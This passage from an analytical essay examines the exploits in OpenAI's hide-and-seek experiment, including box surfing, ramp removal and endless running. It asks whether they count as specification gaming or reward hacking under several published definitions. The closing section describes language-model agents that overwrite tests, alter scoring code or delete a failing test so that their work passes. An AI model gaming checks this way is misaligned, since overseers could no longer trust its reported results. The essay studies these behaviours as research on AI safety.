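OpenAI left the opposing agents to counter box surfing, at least in the experiments it published. Baker and colleagues do not say whether anyone considered changing the rules. Surfing appears so late in training that the team may have found it only when a run was nearly over. But it appeared in several experiments, and unless OpenAI ran them all at the same time, it could have changed the movement rule or the grab between them but evidently did not. The released grab code has no check against surfing, and a fix is unlikely now that OpenAI has archived *Environment generation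 code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* and expects no updates.

Less is documented about **ramp removal**. The only documented measure relevant to it is the quadrant version's penalty for taking objects outside, and the purpose of that penalty is unknown. Nobody has reported a response from OpenAI or the seekers in the main version.

There is no documented response to ramp launching. The obvious penalty, for seekers high off the ground, would also have punished seekers who climbed into a fort by ramp. Hiders could have countered launching with the methods they already used against ordinary ramp use, particularly taking the ramps into the fort. If they did, the training statistics would look the same as for ordinary ramp defense.

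OpenAI's penalty for being near the wall was meant to keep hiders near the food, not to punish the trapping of seekers as an exploit. Baker and colleagues varied that penalty, but they describe no change that would have made trapping impossible.

OpenAI's documented penalties for agents' movements all concern where agents go, not how they move or what they do with boxes inside the arena. This suggests that OpenAI intervened when agents left the arena and otherwise let them carry on, which is a more practical distinction than any of the five grounds. OpenAI penalized endless running, which takes place outside the arena, but did not prevent surfing or the corner trap, which take place inside. Ramp removal also fits if the quadrant penalty was meant to prevent it, which is unknown. But location cannot explain the labels, because ramp launching also takes place inside the arena and OpenAI did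 not count it as a strategy.

### Whether surfing made the result look better

OpenAI had something to gain from leaving surfing in, and a skeptic could say that it treated a flaw as a discovery because that made a better story. Without surfing, there would have been no surf defense, and the main experiment would have ended with four stages instead of six. Surfing was also the surprise of the main experiment, and Quanta Magazine mentioned it in the caption of its opening picture. Wojciech Jaśkowski asked whether any of the results were surprising after Dota and StarCraft, which would have been harder to answer with only forts and ramps.

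There is no public evidence that OpenAI kept surfing in order to make the result more impressive. Baker and colleagues explain the cause of surfing in the passage that introduces it, and they name surfing first when they list the inaccuracies that agents exploited. They would be unlikely to disclose the flaw this way if they were trying to pass it off as an achievement. They also could have presented two ramp tricks as further stages, but did not.

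OpenAI disclosed the exploit, so it wasn't hiding anything, but whether six was the right number to advertise is still an open question. The paper's abstract reports "clear evidence" of six phases without mentioning that the fifth depends on an unrealistic movement rule. OpenAI's post also opens with six strategies, and the explanation comes only with the videos near the end. Someone who read only the beginning of either would reasonably assume that all six were the kind of behavior the designers had hoped for. A sentence about the movement rule in the abstract would have prevented this misunderstanding.

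Most of the paper's conclusions depend little on the number of stages. The experiments on batch size and the value function stop at ramp defense or earlier. The comparison with novelty rewards relies mainly on shelter construction, which is also the abstract's first example of what the agents learned. The claim that competition can lead agents to use objects as tools is about as strong with four stages as with six.

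Surfing matters more for the claim that competition can carry agents beyond what their designers expect. The agents did exceed expectations, but through a movement rule whose consequences the designers had not worked out. In a more realistic world, seekers might have found another way past ramp defense after another few hundred million episodes, or they might have been stuck there for good. OpenAI could have tested this by making the movement rule realistic and training for as long as before, but Baker and colleagues report no such run.

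## Whether the exploits are specification gaming

AI safety researchers use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for cases where an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not want. Many use the two terms interchangeably, but the main definitions differ on what has to go wrong for a case to count, and box surfing fits some definitions better than others.

OpenAI's paper only hints at whether the exploits are specification gaming. When Baker and colleagues call for environments without "unwanted behaviors", they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). That paper covers five kinds of accident, including reward hacking, so the citation alone doesn't show that they classify the exploits as reward hacking.

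### The main definitions

Amodei and colleagues say reward hacking happens when a designer's objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their examples include an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and closes its eyes, and an agent that finds a programming error in the code that computes its reward. They point out that, to the agent, such an error is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other way of earning reward.

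In hide-and-seek, too, nothing in a seeker's observations or score distinguishes riding a box from dragging one. This limits what the agent can tell apart, but it doesn't show whether the designers got the behavior they wanted.

The usual definition of specification gaming comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, whose *Specification gaming* (2020) describes it as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their main example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

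Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. Their examples of specification gaming therefore include a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They consider the underlying problem to be the designer's false assumption about the simulated physics, rather than the simulator bug itself.

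Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a mathematical test. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the first reward and lowers the second. If the first is the proxy (the reward the designer wrote down) and the second is the true reward (what the designer wanted), an agent can improve its score while making the outcome worse.

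In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the true rewards are 1 and 2. This proxy is therefore hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it is unhackable because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises one reward while lowering the other.

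The test takes the environment as given, including how each action changes the state of the world. In hide-and-seek, the movement force and any contact errors are therefore part of the environment. Surfing can fail the test only if the true reward counts against it.

### The reward, the rules and the arithmetic

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the environment allows glitches or unintended interactions. They call the boundary fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together. For hide-and-seek, it helps to also distinguish, within the environment, between the rules of the simulated world and how accurately the simulator computes them, because a badly chosen rule needs a different fix from a badly computed collision.

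**Endless running** is the clearest case of a gap in the reward, which by itself took no account of where a hider was. Even a perfectly accurate simulator would have let hiders run away. Dharna and colleagues say that a flawed reward generally calls for a new reward and a flawed environment for a new environment, and OpenAI's documented fix changed the reward. A closed outer wall might also have worked, which is one reason the line between reward flaws and environment flaws is fuzzy.

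Box surfing comes from the environment's rules for movement and grabbing. A seeker that surfs into a fort does see the hiders, so the +1 reward it receives is correct.

**Ramp removal** depends on numerical accuracy, if OpenAI's remark about contact physics is right. Here too the reward measured what it was meant to, since hiders in a fort that no seeker can enter really are hidden.

**Ramp launching** is harder to classify. If seekers gained height from overlapping surfaces, it belongs in the same category as ramp removal. If they gained it by running up a slope into a wall, they may have just used ramps in a way nobody had thought of, without exploiting any fault.

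A simple experiment could distinguish flaws in the environment's rules from numerical errors in the physics engine by running the same scripted actions with shorter and shorter physics steps. A ramp that got through a wall because the engine detected the contact too late should eventually stop getting through, while a surfing seeker should travel about as far as before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which lists simulator bugs separately from reward hacking, also suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behavior. A scripted policy could surely reproduce surfing, so that check alone would not show which kind of fault was responsible.

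### The argument that surfing is specification gaming

The argument has four premises:

1. A task's specification includes its environment as well as its reward.
2. The designers assumed that an agent standing on a box could not carry the box along.
3. Seekers earned reward because this assumption was false.
4. The designers did not want seekers to earn reward in this way.

On this argument, the seekers met the literal specification without producing the intended outcome.

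The first premise follows Krakovna and colleagues' usage. The second is a safe inference, because Baker and colleagues were surprised by surfing and called it an inaccuracy in the environment's design. The third is hard to dispute, because once the hiders had locked the ramps far away, seekers outside a well-built fort had no other known way in.

The fourth premise is weaker, because Baker and colleagues call surfing unwanted but also call it a strategy. Even if they didn't want it, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an agent can reach the intended outcome by a method nobody intended.

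Victoria Krakovna's public list of examples suggests that this gap doesn't matter much. Her introduction to the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, calls specification gaming "a somewhat vague category" that refers to clear hacks and not to solutions that are merely suboptimal. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes agents that did win. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, won a fleet-design tournament two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for instance by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenseless ships. In a simulated football game, a player facing only the goalkeeper kicked the ball out of bounds. The goalkeeper had to throw it back in, which left the player a clear shot at the goal.

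If these examples count as specification gaming, there is a good case that box surfing does too. Both examples also show how hard it is to say what the designer wanted, since a football coach might welcome the second one.

### The argument that it is not

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. An agent games a specification only if it fails to achieve the intended outcome.
2. The intended outcome for a seeker is to see the hiders.
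3. A surfing seeker sees the hiders.

It follows that surfing is an unusual way of doing the task, not a way of avoiding it.

The first premise follows the wording of the DeepMind definition, and the third is a fact about the game. Two well-known cases of specification gaming show what surfing lacks. In one, people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The judges recorded successes that had not happened, and the researchers had to add visual depth cues.

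In the other, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. According to Dharna and colleagues, it scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Surfing into a fort is different, because an observer would agree that the seeker had found the hiders, even if it reached them in a strange way.

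The second premise is the weak one. Baker and colleagues write that seekers "are tasked with keeping vision of the hiders", but the task they gave the agents may differ from what they wanted out of the experiment, since nobody at OpenAI needed the hiders found.

### What the designers wanted

The main difference between the two arguments is therefore the intended objective, which could have been to win at hide-and-seek, to win by realistic means, or to produce interesting behavior. Skalse and colleagues' test gives a different answer for each. The theory behind it covers a single learner in an environment with a finite number of states, so we can apply it only loosely, by freezing the hiders' policy, treating the hiders as part of the arena, and ignoring that positions vary continuously.

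If the goal was to win, the true reward is the visibility reward that OpenAI used. The proxy and the true reward are then the same function, so they rank every pair of policies in the same order. By this test, surfing is not specification gaming, and neither is any other method a seeker might use to see hiders.

**If the goal was to win by realistic means**, suppose the true reward gives no credit for hiders seen as a result of surfing. A seeker that surfs into the fort 60 timesteps into the main phase scores +24 on the proxy but only −144 on the true reward. Compare it with a seeker that never surfs and glimpses a hider through a gap for five timesteps. That seeker scores −134 on both. The proxy prefers the surfer and the true reward prefers the other seeker, so the proxy is hackable. (The true reward would need a record of whether the seeker had surfed, since a hider in view looks the same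 either way.)

This result would hold even if the designers disapproved less and gave the surfer partial credit, for a true score of −44. Suppose the hiders are careless enough that an ordinary seeker can keep one in view throughout the main phase. That seeker could toss a coin at the start of each episode, play perfectly on heads and do nothing on tails, averaging 0 on both measures. The surfer would score higher than this seeker on the proxy (24 to 0) but lower on the true reward (−44 to 0).

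Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant. Almost any difference between what designers reward and what they want therefore makes the reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee that any agent will hack it. Under this reading, the test can show that OpenAI's reward left room for an exploit, but the same is true of almost any reward.

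**If the goal was interesting behavior**, the test does not really apply. It needs a reward that depends on the state of the arena and the agent's action, but how interesting a behavior is also depends on what agents have done before. The first seeker to surf was more interesting than the ten-thousandth, even if both made the same movements. Judged informally, surfing served this goal well because it gave the hiders a new problem.

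The corner trap in the food protection game fits the definition of specification gaming better than box surfing does, because Baker and colleagues wanted large forts and the reward produced the trap instead. They still praised the trap as efficient and effective.

The table extends these judgments to the other exploits. Each entry is an informal judgment of whether the exploit would count as specification gaming under the goal in question.

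| Exploit | Where the design failed | Goal: to win at hide-and-seek | Goal: to win by realistic means | Goal: to produce interesting behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Rules of the world | No | Yes | No, since it led to a new defense |
| Ramp launching | Numerical accuracy, or nowhere | No | Only if it needed a contact error | Unclear |
| Ramp removal | Numerical accuracy | No, unless ramps have to stay in play | Yes | Probably, since it leaves seekers with less to try |
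| Endless running | Reward | Yes, if the game has a boundary | Yes, for the same reason | Probably, since it replaces fort building |

Endless running is the only exploit that counts as specification gaming under the first goal, and only if the boundary is part of the game. Suppose the true reward treats a hider outside the play area as seen. Before OpenAI added its penalty, a hider that ran away for the whole main phase scored 144 on the proxy and would have scored −144 on the true reward. A hider whose fort lasted 60 timesteps scored −24 on both, so the two measures ranked the hiders in opposite orders.

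Baker and colleagues never say which of the three goals they had, but their introduction suggests a mixture of the last two. They hope that competition in "physically grounded" environments could eventually let agents acquire an unlimited number of skills relevant to humans. Surfing was a new skill, but a walking creature could not use it. It seems fair to call surfing specification gaming in DeepMind's broad sense, as long as it is clear that the fault was in the movement and grabbing rules. "Reward hacking" is a more misleading name because the reward itself worked.

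Krakovna and colleagues also explain why researchers might still welcome such behavior. An agent that finds a loophole has shown that its learning algorithm works, so the loophole is unimportant if the aim is to develop better algorithms, but it is a problem if the agent is meant to do something useful in the world. They place surprising solutions on a spectrum from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, which startled Go experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. OpenAI's experiment was mostly research into learning, which makes the company's enthusiasm for surfing easier to understand.

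### A definition that asks what actually happened

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes Skalse and colleagues' test as too restrictive and proposes one based on how much true reward the agent earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) summarizes this definition. If the proxy and the true reward are correlated under a reference policy, the proxy is hackable when the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

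For hide-and-seek, a natural reference is a seeker from the fourth stage, just before surfing appeared. If that seeker never surfs, the visibility reward and a reward for realistic seeing are perfectly correlated, and nobody watching its games could have told them apart. They diverge only once training produces a seeker that surfs. Amodei and colleagues describe the same pattern under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

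Surfing could then count as reward hacking only if it lowered the seekers' realistic score. That might have happened if they spent their time fetching boxes while hiders stood in plain view, but not if they still took every ordinary chance to see a hider. OpenAI did not report separate scores for hiders seen with and without surfing, so there is no way to check.

### How lists and surveys describe the exploits

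Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes hide-and-seek but describes it partly wrongly. The entry says that the agents found ways to exploit "the physics simulator", and quotes OpenAI's captions for all four exploits. This description fits ramp removal and may fit ramp launching, but it doesn't fit endless running, which exploited the lack of a penalty. It is also doubtful for box surfing, which the quoted caption attributes to the way agents apply forces to themselves. The broader phrase "exploit the environment" would cover all four.

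*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, cites "surfing" on boxes as a case of simulated robots exploiting bugs in a simulation to move in physically impossible ways. The agents were not robots, and surfing does not seem to have involved a physics engine error. Rudner and Toner also restrict "specification" to the objective and say in a note that they leave out other parts of the design. By that definition, surfing is a poor example of a specification problem, because the objective correctly rewarded seekers for seeing hiders.

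Dharna and colleagues classify the hide-and-seek exploits as exploits of the environment, which fits surfing and the better-documented ramp trick but fits endless running less well. They too call surfing a bug in the physics simulator, even though they quote OpenAI's explanation that it comes from how the agents move. The mistake is understandable, since "simulator" can loosely mean everything in the simulated world. But it matters to anyone trying to prevent surfing, because a more accurate physics engine would still allow it.

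Other recent taxonomies would classify the exploits differently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first treats reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms, then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. Another of the six is exploiting environmental bugs, so surfing would probably belong there and endless running under specification gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses specification gaming as the general term and says reward hacking emphasizes exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation method. By that usage, surfing could be specification gaming without being reward hacking.

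### Language-model agents

Work on language models now draws similar distinctions. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) separates agents that interfere with the test environment, for example by overwriting tests or altering the scoring code, from models whose answers exploit a checker's mistaken assumptions about what counts as correct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes four mechanisms of reward hacking and warns against combining them into a single rate. None of the hide-and-seek exploits resembles overwriting a test, because the agents could move boxes and ramps but had no way to alter the code that computed their score.

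Dharna and colleagues place hide-and-seek alongside newer cases and argue that large pretrained models have not solved these problems and can make them worse. However, a coding agent that deletes a failing test has usually received written instructions and has learned from human writing what tests are for, so it makes sense to ask whether it disregarded what its users wanted. The hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, had no language and no knowledge of what their designers wanted, and nothing in their training indicated that they were supposed to move boxes only from the floor.
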